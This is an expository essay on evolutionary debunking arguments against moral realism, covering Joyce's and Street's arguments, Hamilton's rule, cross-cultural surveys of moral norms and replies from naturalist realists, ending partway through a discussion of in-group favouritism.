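# Evolutionary debunking arguments and naturalist replies about tracking moral truth

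## What is a debunking argument, and what does a moral realist claim?

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the origin of moral beliefs to cast doubt on whether anyone is entitled to hold them. Their proponents hold that natural selection shaped much of what human beings find right and wrong, that selection favours whatever helps an organism leave descendants, and that people would therefore hold many of their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. Most of the literature responds to two versions published in 2006, Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* and Richard Joyce's book *The Evolution of Morality*. Both belong to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and how anyone could know them. The usual target in metaethics is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

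### The belief pill

Joyce explains the basic idea of a debunking argument with a thought experiment, quoted in Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe he lost. You have always believed that he lost, but then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce thinks, plausibly, that your confidence should drop. The discovery doesn't suggest that Napoleon won, and your belief is in fact true. But you no longer have a reason to hold it, because the pill would have given you the same belief whatever had happened in 1815. You would need a reason from another source, such as a history book.

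Epistemologists call information of this kind a defeater. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two kinds. Suppose every swan you have seen is white, and you conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells you that some are not. His testimony is a rebutting defeater, because it gives you a reason to think your conclusion is false. Now Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it removes your reason to infer that some swans are not white from the fact that Herbert said so. It is not evidence about the colour of swans, and Herbert may still be right by accident.

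Learning about the pill undercuts the belief, while a reliable dispatch from the battlefield announcing a French victory would rebut it. Evolutionary debunkers claim to have found an undercutting defeater for moral belief, so pointing out that they haven't shown any moral belief to be false doesn't answer them. Pollock adds that defeaters can themselves be defeated. For example, if Simon turned out to be a poor judge of ornithologists, Herbert's word would count again. Someone who accepts the evolutionary story can still hope to defeat the debunkers' defeater by showing that the story does not disconnect moral belief from moral truth.

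### Causes and reasons

An old objection to debunking arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, takes the objection seriously and illustrates it with Karl Marx. According to one medical hypothesis, Marx's views on alienation grew out of an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if this is true, his theory should still be judged by the arguments he gave for it, which the diagnosis does not affect.

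Kahane accepts this as a general rule about how to treat other people's claims but denies that it covers every case. If someone decides whether to believe something by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, and on any plausible view she cannot keep it once she learns how she formed it. The problem is that the coin flip does not track the truth, not that the belief has a cause, since every belief has one. Kahane calls causes that do not track the truth "off-track", and most of them are much less random than a coin flip. His example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite too.

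Moral beliefs may be more vulnerable to debunking than Marx's theory was, because many of them rest on no argument. Marx had arguments, and even if the disease set him thinking, he might have later found good reasons that sustained his belief. But most people asked why pain is bad in itself can only reply that it plainly is. Kahane argues that justification in ethics eventually reaches intuitions of this kind, and when someone debunks the intuition, there may be nothing else to support the belief.

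### A schema for debunking

Kahane reduces the arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal premise: a process X explains why a person believes that *p*.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief that *p* is unjustified.

For a moral example, take a belief from Street's list of widespread human judgements, that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers. Biologists have a ready account of the tendency behind it in kin selection: genes that dispose an animal to help its relatives spread, because the relatives carry copies of the same genes. The schema then reads:

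1. People believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers because they have a strong intuition that they do, and kin selection explains the intuition.
2. Kin selection does not track moral truth. It would have favoured the intuition whether or not parents really have such an obligation.
3. So people are not justified in believing that they owe more to their own children than to strangers.

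The conclusion is only about the belief, so parents may well owe their children more than they owe strangers. The argument also does not directly support the rival view that strangers have an equal claim, since, as Kahane remarks, the beliefs on both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations.

The first premise is stronger than it seems. The off-track process has to explain the belief in a way that leaves no room for a truth-tracking one, not just appear somewhere in the belief's history. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this does not undermine his belief. Kahane admits that the available evolutionary explanations are a long way from filling in the empirical detail. He thinks a debunker may only need to show that *some* such explanation is significantly more plausible than the claim that the belief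 came from a truth-tracking process. Arguing that a moral disposition spread by genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is) and was never an adaptation does not help the other side, because drift is even more like a coin flip than selection is.

The second premise is about a particular subject matter, in this case morality. Natural selection also produced human eyesight, but hardly anyone concludes that we should stop trusting what we see. As Sinclair explains Joyce's view, the capacity to make judgements about boulders plausibly evolved in part because it kept our ancestors informed about where the boulders were, whereas the capacity to make moral judgements evolved because of the cooperative behaviour it produced. If Joyce is right, an evolutionary origin casts doubt on moral judgements but not on judgements about boulders. The two sides disagree mainly about whether he is right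 about morality.

### What the realist claims

The second premise makes sense only if there is a moral truth that evolution could have tracked but did not. Realists think there are moral truths. Baker-Hytch's *Debunking Arguments in Parallel* adopts Russ Shafer-Landau's three-part definition of realism: sincere moral judgements express beliefs; some of those beliefs are true; and no one's attitudes, even those of an idealised judge, make them true. Philosophers call the last part stance-independence. For a realist, "cruelty is wrong" is true, and it would stay true even if everyone came to enjoy cruelty and no amount of reflection changed that.

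Street defines realism more broadly, as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our *evaluative attitudes*. Value here includes reasons for action and what is worthwhile, as well as right and wrong. By evaluative attitudes she means desires, feelings of approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies to see one thing as counting in favour of another, and value judgements.

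The word "independently" still allows some moral truths to depend on the attitudes of the person being judged. She gives the example of Hitler. If he had valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide, it would have been false that he was morally depraved. A realist can accept this because his attitudes, like his actions, are part of what we are judging. Given that he did value genocide, the realist holds that he was depraved whatever anyone thinks about it, including Hitler himself, now or after any amount of reflection. Similarly, whether an act is cruel may depend on what the agent wanted or enjoyed, but the realist holds that cruelty is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

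Constructivists deny that last claim. They hold that moral truths are fixed by what follows from the attitudes of creatures who value things. In the version Street uses as an illustration, a person's reasons depend on the judgements she would hold in *reflective equilibrium*, the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements to one another until they fit. On a view like this, cruelty is wrong for a person if her values, thought through, condemn it. A man who sees nothing wrong in tormenting animals can still be mistaken if the rest of what he cares about counts against it. Constructivists and realists disagree about a tormentor whose values are perfectly coherent and contain nothing that counts against cruelty. The realist says he is wrong about something. A constructivist of this kind must either accept that he is not or show that no such person is possible.

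Realists also disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which can cause things and which people can study empirically. In the standard comparison, wrongness might turn out to be a property such as hindering the flourishing of our species, just as water turned out to be H₂O. "Cruelty is wrong" would then describe an observable effect of cruelty on people. Non-naturalists agree that cruelty has this effect but hold that its wrongness is a further fact, which is irreducibly normative and causes nothing.

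Not every naturalist is a realist in Street's sense. If wrongness were the property of being disapproved of by most people, it would be natural but not stance-independent. Baker-Hytch thinks debunking arguments threaten non-naturalists more clearly than they threaten naturalists, but Street argues that they threaten any naturalist who is a realist in her sense.

### Sceptical and conditional versions

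Kahane points out that debunkers often overlook how much their arguments depend on realism, which he calls "objectivism". If our deepest concerns are themselves the source of value, there is no independent standard they could fail to match, so it makes little sense to worry that evolution distorted them. Sinclair disagrees, because he thinks a debunker need only assume that moral judgements are the kind of thing that can be justified, which some antirealists also accept. Street's argument, however, is explicitly about realism.

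A debunker can therefore use the argument in two ways, which Korman (2019) names in *Debunking arguments*. A *sceptical* debunking argument concludes that the beliefs in question are unjustified. A *conditional* one concludes only that anyone who holds a certain theory must regard them as unjustified, which counts against the theory. Joyce's argument is sceptical. He thinks ordinary moral talk purports to describe attitude-independent requirements, and he concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs. Street's argument is conditional. She thinks realists must either deny any relation between evolutionary influence and moral truth or claim that selection favoured grasping that truth, and that neither option is acceptable. She concludes that realism is mistaken about what makes cruelty wrong, not that we should stop believing it is wrong.

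### Global and local debunking

Joyce and Street argue globally. Supposing that realism is true, Joyce argues against all moral beliefs and Street against all evaluative ones. Other writers argue locally, against a chosen group of beliefs. Joshua Greene's work on trolley cases is the best-known example. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but impermissible to push someone onto the track to save five. Greene suggests that the second reaction is an evolved aversion to "up close and personal" violence, and that killing at a distance is too recent to trigger it. Peter Singer asks why it should matter morally that a way of killing was available a million years ago. Both use the explanation to argue against deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they bring about the best result, and both hope the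 argument does not also undermine utilitarianism. Kahane worries that the concern for other people on which utilitarians build has an evolutionary history too.

### Where the argument came from

The evolutionary idea behind debunking arguments appears in Darwin, who wrote that if human beings had evolved to live like bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Harman (1977) later posed the explanatory challenge without appealing to evolution. In *Ethics and observation*, he imagines you watching some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You see that it is wrong, and Harman asks whether your reaction is due to the actual wrongness of the act or merely to a moral "sense" that you may owe to your upbringing. He contrasts this case, as a course page from Pomona College summarises, with a physicist who observes a vapour trail in a cloud chamber.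 On Harman's view, our moral thoughts would be the same if there were no moral facts to observe, and nothing similar holds for observations in science.

Ruse and Wilson (1986) gave an evolutionary version of the argument in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*. They argued that human beings inherit biases of mental development that give morality an "illusion of objectivity", and that an intelligent species with a different history might feel just as sure that cannibalism was right. Since we would think about right and wrong as we do even if no objective morality existed, they called such a morality redundant and concluded that there are no objective ethical premises. The belief pill suggests why this conclusion about what exists goes too far. The pill made the battle redundant in explaining your belief, but Napoleon still lost it. Twenty years later, Joyce and Street independently moved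 the argument to what people are justified in believing. Joyce starts with why human beings evolved to have moral concepts at all, while Street starts with why evolution left us tending to make these value judgements and not others.

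## How far has evolution shaped what people judge right and wrong?

Joyce's argument requires that natural selection produced the capacity for moral judgement, while Street's requires that it influenced which judgements people make. Street claims only that her philosophical argument succeeds if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes. She calls her evolutionary claims speculations and warns against assuming that every observable trait is an adaptation. But she builds on two theories that biologists use to explain how a tendency to help others can spread, even though helping reduces the helper's own chances of surviving or reproducing.

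### Two ways for helping to spread

The first theory is kin selection. Suppose a gene disposes an animal to help a relative. Helping costs the animal *c*, measured in offspring it will not have, and gives the relative *b* extra offspring. The coefficient *r* measures how likely the relative is to carry a copy of the same gene, given how closely the two are related. On average, then, the gene loses *c* through the helper and gains *r* times *b* through the relative. It spreads when

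*rb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. If an act has *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling, because *r* is 1/2 and *rb* is 1.5, which is more than *c*. Selection does not favour helping a first cousin, because *r* is 1/8 and *rb* is only 0.375. The act would have to give a cousin more than eight extra offspring before a tendency to perform it could spread in this way.

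The rule does not predict that relatives will always be kind to one another. Suppose a mother can move food from an older child to a younger full sibling, so that the older child loses 2 and the younger gains 3. She is equally related to both, so selection favours a mother who moves the food. But the older child's genes lose 2 and gain only half of 3, so selection also favours a child who resists. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, use conflicts of this kind to argue that a bare appeal to kin selection explains little about family morality. What kin selection predicts depends on the size of the gains and losses, which debunkers rarely specify.

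The second theory, reciprocal altruism, covers unrelated individuals. With the same losses and gains as before, two strangers who help each other each gain 3 and lose 1, for a net gain of 2. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither helps, neither gains or loses anything. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so selection favours refusing in a single meeting.

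Repeated meetings change the result. An individual who plays tit-for-tat helps at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the partner did last time. Over ten meetings, two such individuals gain 20 each, while one who always refuses gains only 3 from a tit-for-tat partner, all at the first meeting. If there is a chance *w* after each meeting that the two will meet again, the expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − *w*), so the reciprocators gain 2/(1 − *w*) each, against the refuser's 3. They do better when *w* is greater than 1/3. In general the condition is *wb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. This shows only that reciprocators can do better than refusers once reciprocators are common. A lone reciprocator in a population of refusers loses 1 to each new partner and never gets it back.

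### Street's evidence

Street lists six judgements about reasons that she thinks people make in all cultures and periods, and pairs each with a reversed judgement that people could have made instead.

| Widespread judgement | Reversed counterpart | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it | Direct benefit to survival |
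| If something would benefit a family member, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it | Kin selection |
| We have greater obligations to help our own children than strangers | We have greater obligations to help strangers | Kin selection |
| If someone has treated you well, that is a reason to treat them well | It is a reason to harm them | Reciprocal altruism |
| If someone is altruistic, that is a reason to admire and reward them | It is a reason to dislike and punish them | Reciprocal altruism |
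| If someone has deliberately harmed you, that is a reason to shun or punish them | It is a reason to seek them out and reward them | Reciprocal altruism |

Creatures that lived by the reversed judgements would walk off cliffs and attack their own young, so they would leave few descendants. Street argues that if such judgements had predominated among our deepest convictions, we would have powerful evidence that selection had done little to shape those convictions. People in fact hold the judgements selection would favour, and she counts this as evidence for her premise.

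This is only weak evidence, because a theory on which people learn all their morality from their elders also predicts that we will find the judgements on the left and not their counterparts. A community that taught its children to value death and betray their friends would not last long either.

Comparing humans with other animals helps more, because chimpanzees don't learn values from human moral teaching. Street points out that a chimpanzee that has received food, grooming or support in a struggle over rank from another seems to experience this as counting in favour of helping that animal in return. She cites the primatologist Frans de Waal and grants that such claims need to be made more precise and tested further. If they hold up, some of what people endorse on reflection is a conscious version of a tendency they share with other apes.

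Selection can act only on heritable traits, and Street thinks it implausible that accepting a judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" is heritable. Upbringing and culture probably explain most of the differences between people over such judgements. She therefore proposes that selection acted on simpler *basic evaluative tendencies*, which are unreflective, non-linguistic tendencies to experience one thing as calling for another. A bird that feels a pull towards feeding its chicks has a primitive tendency of this kind. The ability to put a reason into words, step back from it and question it came much later, on top of these tendencies.

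On this picture the influence of selection on moral judgement is indirect. People can notice a tendency in themselves and reject it, and Street thinks selection probably favoured flexibility above all. What she claims is that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways. She gives three examples:

- **Lions.** Males would often feel that the situation demanded killing offspring that were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them.
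- **Bonobos.** People would experience sex with many different partners as called for in all kinds of circumstances.
- **Social insects.** People would feel an overwhelming pull towards the good of the whole community and would value their own survival only as far as it served that good.

Her argument requires only this counterfactual. She does not need to explain how the tendencies affect the judgements, or to trace any particular person's belief to a gene, since selection explains how common a trait is in a population, not why one individual has it.

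### Norms across cultures

Street offers no data for her claim that the six judgements are widespread. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse 2019) quotes the philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, who complained in 2010 that researchers had not even shown that every culture has moral norms. Curry and his colleagues tried to supply some of the missing evidence. They hold that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation, and predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

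To test this, they sampled 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, and three coders decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. The behaviour counted as good in 961 of the 962 resulting observations. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. In seven other passages, people in Chuuk approved of respect for property.

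The coders did not find all seven values in every society. They found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping kin in 47, helping the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32 and fair division in only 9. Curry and colleagues think gaps in the ethnographies explain much of this variation, because they found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The near-perfect score therefore means that when the sources recorded a moral verdict on one of these behaviours, it was almost always favourable.

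Some features of the coding made a favourable result easier to get. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval under the instructions. Two of the three coders had co-written the study, though the third did not know the hypothesis. The coders often disagreed at first about whether a paragraph contained relevant evidence, especially on fair division, but they never disagreed about whether a behaviour was considered good or bad.

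In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to search the texts for words connected with the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every cultural region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. They also checked the program against the earlier hand coding. Both studies draw on the same archive and look for the same seven values, so the second is not an independent test of the first.

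Neither study was designed to find out what else people moralise. In a published comment on the 60-society paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom notes that people everywhere seem to moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection with cooperation. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* raises a similar doubt about whether theories of universal moral foundations cover the full range of concerns in non-Western societies. It starts from traditional lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment and looks for moral categories in them.

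### What shared norms show about selection

Bloom's other complaint, which bears more directly on debunking, is that Curry and colleagues attribute shared morals to a mixture of instincts, intuitions, inventions and institutions without saying which morals are innate and which people learn. Their survey could not have settled this, because a practice can be widespread without being innate. People in most hot places cover their heads in the sun, for example, because intelligent creatures facing the same problem tend to find the same solution. Levy and Levy use this example to argue that a universal ban on indiscriminate harm could be explained without natural selection.

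They also suspect that the universals are only superficial. Nearly every society prohibits incest, but societies disagree about which relatives the ban covers. All or nearly all restrict harm, but some allow their members to harm outsiders, and others allow them to harm women or disabled people within the group. In economic games, the amounts players offer and the smallest offers they will accept vary widely between societies.

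These findings are compatible with the surveys. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or what they did when it clashed with another. They had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others. The norms look alike everywhere only when described broadly. An inherited tendency that culture develops in different directions would produce this pattern, but so would a problem that every society has to solve. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether the tendencies appear in infants and related species, and how far genes account for differences between people. Levy and Levy report that the few studies of the heritability of moral and political attitudes have had mixed results.

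### By-product or product of culture

Levy and Levy think that most scientists who study the question believe the content of moral norms comes mainly from culture. Their best argument is that attitudes to slavery, the position of women and the rights of gay people have changed dramatically within a few centuries, and some within decades, while natural selection needs many generations.

Critics also suspect Street of picking convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect the interests of future generations, though neither belief has an obvious reproductive advantage. Other beliefs that look advantageous, such as that philandering is permissible or that contraception is wrong, are far from universal. Street can reply that culture and reflection have moved these judgements away from our evolved tendencies. That is fair, but the more she relies on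 this reply, the less of our morality she can explain by evolution.

Another objection is that the models of altruism explain behaviour, not belief. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the actor thinks or feels. Hamilton's rule applies to ants as well as to parents. Street must also explain why selection produced the behaviour through a felt reason if the rule is to account for the judgement that we owe more to our own children. Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, finds the same gap at a later stage of evolution, between the chimpanzee's tendency and the human judgement. Language and better impulse control had to develop in between, and these or other new capacities may have contributed more to moral judgement than the old tendencies did.

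Joyce's premise faces different problems. He suggests that selection favoured a moral conscience because people who see cooperation as a requirement are less likely to give in to short-term temptation. Isserow replies that emotions such as guilt could already curb this temptation, as the economist Robert Frank has argued, so there may have been little pressure to evolve a separate moral faculty. Joyce also believes that moral judgement requires language. But language is a cooperative practice, so our ancestors must have been fairly good cooperators before they could make moral judgements.

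Joyce supports his view with research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children of about three already distinguish moral rules from conventions. Levy and Levy cite later studies in which the distinction appears much later, in some cases only in the late teens, and people in different countries draw it in different places. Brazilians, for example, condemned as immoral some unusual sexual acts that Americans found merely unconventional. Brain-imaging studies have also not found a region that is active in all moral judgements and only in them. These findings remove much of Joyce's evidence but do not refute him, since selection could have built a moral sense out of older parts.

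Moral judgement may be a by-product of evolution rather than an adaptation. The biologist Francisco Ayala thinks it arises from three intellectual abilities: anticipating the consequences of one's actions, judging some things more desirable than others, and choosing between courses of action. Selection favoured these abilities for other reasons, such as their use in making tools, and morality came with them. Isserow reports that Ayala also denies that our biology significantly influences moral codes. She thinks he overstates his case, because other apes show empathy and perhaps a sense of fairness, and because norms that arouse our emotions spread more easily. Still, she regards by-product accounts as a serious alternative that a realist might welcome if the same general intelligence can also discover moral truths, though Street disputes this.

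### Not knowing which history is ours

Isserow thinks that the evidence about ancestral minds and environments is too thin to decide among these accounts, and that there are probably good hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. She concludes that we should suspend judgement about whether our moral faculties have a debunking history, meaning one that leaves them unconnected to moral truth.

Isserow builds a new sceptical argument on our ignorance of how our moral judgments evolved, even though that ignorance leaves the traditional debunker without a premise and so might be expected to help the realist. If our history was the kind debunkers describe, we have no moral knowledge. If it was the other kind, we do, assuming there are no further grounds for doubt. Since we don't know which kind it was, we don't know whether we have moral knowledge.

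This conclusion alone does not threaten moral knowledge, because people can know something without knowing that they know it. To reach scepticism, Isserow uses the example of Leia, who takes part in an experiment in which some subjects receive a placebo and others a drug that gives them beliefs about the colours of shapes, regardless of the real colours. Nobody tells Leia which pill she got or how many subjects received each. She sees a square and writes "yellow", but she can't say whether she formed this belief reliably. Isserow argues that her suspended judgement is itself an undercutting defeater, so even if Leia got the placebo and the square is yellow, she does not know that it is. Realists who suspend judgement about the origin of their moral beliefs are in the same position. They can't escape it by replying that gratuitous killing just seems obviously wrong, because the reliability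 of such intuitions is in doubt.

The case depends on how little Leia knows. If the experimenters had told her that only one subject in a thousand got the drug, she could reasonably go on trusting her eyes. Isserow's argument therefore works only if our evidence about the moral past is too poor for us to estimate even roughly how likely a debunking history is. She thinks it is that poor, but adds that people with independent reason to trust their moral faculties, such as a belief that God guided evolution, may escape the argument. A realist who thinks the by-product account is clearly more probable could also escape it, but would have to defend that judgment with evidence.

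### How strong a premise is left?

The evidence supports a modest version of Street's premise fairly well. Selection very likely helped make human parents, like other mammals, care for their young, and human morality would very likely look different if we had the instincts of lions. Cultural explanations do not rule out this influence, because culture works on creatures who already care about some things more than others. A norm that told parents to abandon their children, for example, would be difficult to teach.

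The stronger claims are less secure. Nobody has confirmed Joyce's proposal that the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation, and Street's claim that selection has "thoroughly saturated" our system of values goes beyond what the surveys and animal comparisons can establish. Selection explains why people care about their children much better than it explains why they came to condemn slavery. A debunker who wants to challenge both attitudes has to account for the culture and reflection that led people to condemn slavery.

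Street thinks any good causal explanation of our values that makes no mention of independent moral truths would create the same difficulty for realists as an evolutionary one. A cultural history could then explain the values that biology does not. Levy and Levy are not convinced, since people who learn from one another may also learn what is true.

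## How does Street's Darwinian dilemma work?

Street takes the influence of selection on our values as given and asks realists how it relates to the independent truths they believe in. The two possible answers are the "horns" of the dilemma. In steps, the argument is:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. If realism is true, some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.
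3. The realist must therefore either deny or assert a relation between the influence of selection and those truths.
4. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
5. If there is a relation, it can only be that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the independent truths.
6. That is a scientific hypothesis, and a better hypothesis explains the same judgements without mentioning evaluative truth.
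7. So realists have no acceptable account of how selection relates to evaluative truth.

Step 3 covers every possibility, so a realist has to resist step 1, 4, 5 or 6.

### Drifting to Bermuda

Suppose the realist denies any relation between selection pressures and evaluative truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. They might carry you there by chance, but the direction they push has nothing to do with where you want to go. Similarly, selection pushed our ancestors towards judgements that helped them leave descendants. If this had nothing to do with evaluative truth, only luck could have made those judgements true.

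How lucky we would have to be depends on how many alternatives there are. If, for each of Street's six widespread judgements, the truth were equally likely to be that judgement or its reversed counterpart, we would expect to be right about three of the six. With a third equally likely possibility, that neither is true, we would expect to be right about two. Street thinks there are vastly more alternatives, since it is logically possible that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a Harvard seminar, quotes a later paper in which she writes that, conceptually, "the independent normative truth could be anything".

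A realist may object that basic moral truths could not have been different, so it isn't luck that our beliefs match them. But the realist still has to explain why selection gave us beliefs that match those truths rather than some of the many other beliefs we could have had.

Street concludes that most of our evaluative judgements would be false. The belief pill example supports only the weaker conclusion that we would have no reason to think them true, though that would still be a serious problem for a realist.

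### Can reflection correct the course?

People have spent thousands of years examining their evolved tendencies and rejecting some of them. Street agrees that any full explanation of our values must include this reflection. But to correct for evolution's influence, reflection would have to draw on something independent of that influence, and she denies that it does.

Street argues that we can assess an evaluative judgement only by holding others fixed. For example, a man who cares less about foreigners than about his neighbours might decide that this is wrong because foreigners suffer just as much. He relies on a fact about suffering and on the judgement that equal suffering deserves equal concern. To test that judgement, he would need another one. If selection contaminated everything he started with, his standards are as suspect as the judgements he is testing. Street compares this to sorting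 contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

Street denies that the same argument undermines science, even though scientists also revise some beliefs in the light of others. She argues that our factual beliefs did not start out mostly wrong. As with Joyce's boulders, we can't explain why spotting fires was useful without mentioning fires.

FitzPatrick, in *Debunking evolutionary debunking of ethical realism* (2015), denies that selection contaminated everything we start with. He thinks evolution gave us the raw mental abilities, but that people have since developed methods of inquiry with their own standards. By following these, he argues, we can think about morality independently of what selection favoured. His example is the Taliban's treatment of girls, which we say is wrong because it is cruel and demeaning and deprives girls of basic human goods for arbitrary reasons. FitzPatrick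 thinks these features really do make it wrong and that we believe it is wrong because we have recognised this, so the wrongness itself helps explain our belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that expressivists, like realists, can say that we reach our moral views largely through autonomous reflection. Expressivists reject realism because they hold that moral judgements express attitudes or commitments, but they need not accept that evolution has saturated our values.

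McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that this reflection needs a starting point. To see that cruelty counts against a practice, you must already have some idea of what makes things wrong. If that idea came from earlier reflection, the earlier reflection needed a starting point too. Eventually you reach a disposition to form moral concepts and apply them to some acts and not others. This disposition precedes any reflection, and debunkers claim that selection shaped it. FitzPatrick also appeals to emotional experience and the right kind of emotional training. McKay answers that our emotional dispositions are part of our evolutionary inheritance if anything is, and that we would need moral knowledge to tell which training is the right kind.

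McKay compares the realist to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. Thinking carefully about the data won't make it accurate. He might correct it with knowledge from another source, but McKay thinks moral thinkers have no other source. They can revise some intuitions in the light of others, which makes them less dependent on the intuitions evolution gave them, but not independent of them.

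FitzPatrick complains that this kind of argument begs the question by assuming that our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay answers that it assumes only that the inputs to reflection are probably misleading, and concludes from this that the outputs are too. This doesn't fully answer FitzPatrick, because he also disputes the claim about the inputs. He thinks that many of our moral intuitions may come from "more recent encounters with value", and that nobody has shown that selection produced nearly all of them. The evidence for evolutionary influence is indeed too weak to show that.

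McKay therefore also needs to show that intuitions not shaped by selection are no more reliable. Russ Shafer-Landau has proposed that realists start from beliefs with no clear reproductive advantage, such as the belief that all people have equal moral value. McKay objects that if such beliefs arose by genetic drift, they are random. If they came from culture, they probably spread because they won converts or made societies richer or better at war, which has nothing to do with whether they are true. McKay adds that our ability to discover other kinds of truth became common because selection kept accurate faculties, so the lack of such filtering counts against an intuition. The claim about culture is the weakest part of this reply, because people may also adopt a moral view after hearing good reasons for it. McKay would say that we can't recognise good moral reasons without relying on suspect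 intuitions, but this assumes that the original intuitions were unreliable.

Another possible reply is to start from moral claims that don't depend on intuition. Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that some moral claims are conceptual truths, so that anyone who fully understands the concepts of cruelty and wrongness can work out that cruelty is wrong. McKay points out that someone who understands the concept of a mermaid knows that all mermaids have tails, but not that there are any mermaids. Similarly, if an act has to be wrong to count as cruel, understanding the concept of cruelty doesn't show that any act is cruel.

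### Two explanations of the same judgements

Street thinks a realist does better to assert a relation between selection and evaluative truth. Many of the judgements that selection encouraged also seem true, and it is hard to believe that this is a coincidence. The obvious explanation, which Derek Parfit suggested to her in correspondence, is that our ancestors benefited from recognising what they had reason to do. Just as selection favoured speed in cheetahs and long necks in giraffes, it may have favoured the ability to respond to reasons in humans. Street calls this the *tracking account*.

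The tracking account is a claim about what happened in evolution, so it has to compete with other scientific explanations. Non-naturalists usually say that moral facts cause nothing, but Street argues that if they adopt the tracking account, they have to give those facts a causal role in human evolution.

Street proposes a rival explanation, the *adaptive link account*. A reflex makes you pull your hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it. Street thinks evaluative judgements evolved to do the same job, which is to link a circumstance to a response that helps the organism reproduce. If you judge that you have a reason to help someone because they helped you, you are more likely to return the favour, and this tended to benefit our ancestors whether or not the judgement was true. Unlike a reflex, a judgement is conscious and you can revise it.

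True beliefs still matter on the adaptive link account, because you can't return a favour unless you know who did it for you. Street attributes this knowledge to our capacity for factual judgement, which tracks our circumstances, while evaluative judgement links those circumstances to responses. She claims that only factual judgement had to track the truth.

### Caring for one's children

Consider the judgement that parents should care for their children. The tracking account explains it like this:

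1. Parents really do have a reason to care for their children.
2. Some of our ancestors were better than others at grasping this truth.
3. Because they grasped it, they took better care of their children.
4. More of their children survived, and they inherited the ability to grasp such truths.

The adaptive link account is shorter:

1. Some of our ancestors had a stronger tendency to feel that a child's needs called for help.
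2. Because of this feeling, they took better care of their children.
3. More of their children survived, and they inherited the tendency.

Street thinks the second explanation is better partly because it is more parsimonious. It explains why the judgement is common without assuming that it is true.

Street also thinks the adaptive link account is clearer than the tracking account, which doesn't explain why grasping independent truths about value would be useful. Not every truth is useful to know. Most organisms would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the ability to do so would use up energy. Animals obviously need to know about fires and predators, which can injure or kill them, but irreducibly normative truths can't physically harm them.

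Parental care shows the problem well, because the care itself kept children alive. If we had in fact owed more to strangers than to our own children, recognizing this and acting on it would have been a disadvantage. Moral naturalists can say more about why knowing moral facts was useful, since they identify moral facts with natural facts, but Street has a separate reply to them.

### Favouring one's own group

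People also have a deep tendency to see the fact that someone is an outsider as a reason to treat them less well. The adaptive link account can readily explain this. People who favoured members of their own group directed most of their help to those who were more likely to be relatives or to help them in return. Reciprocity is beneficial only between people who are likely enough to meet again, which is usually true of neighbours but often not of passing strangers.

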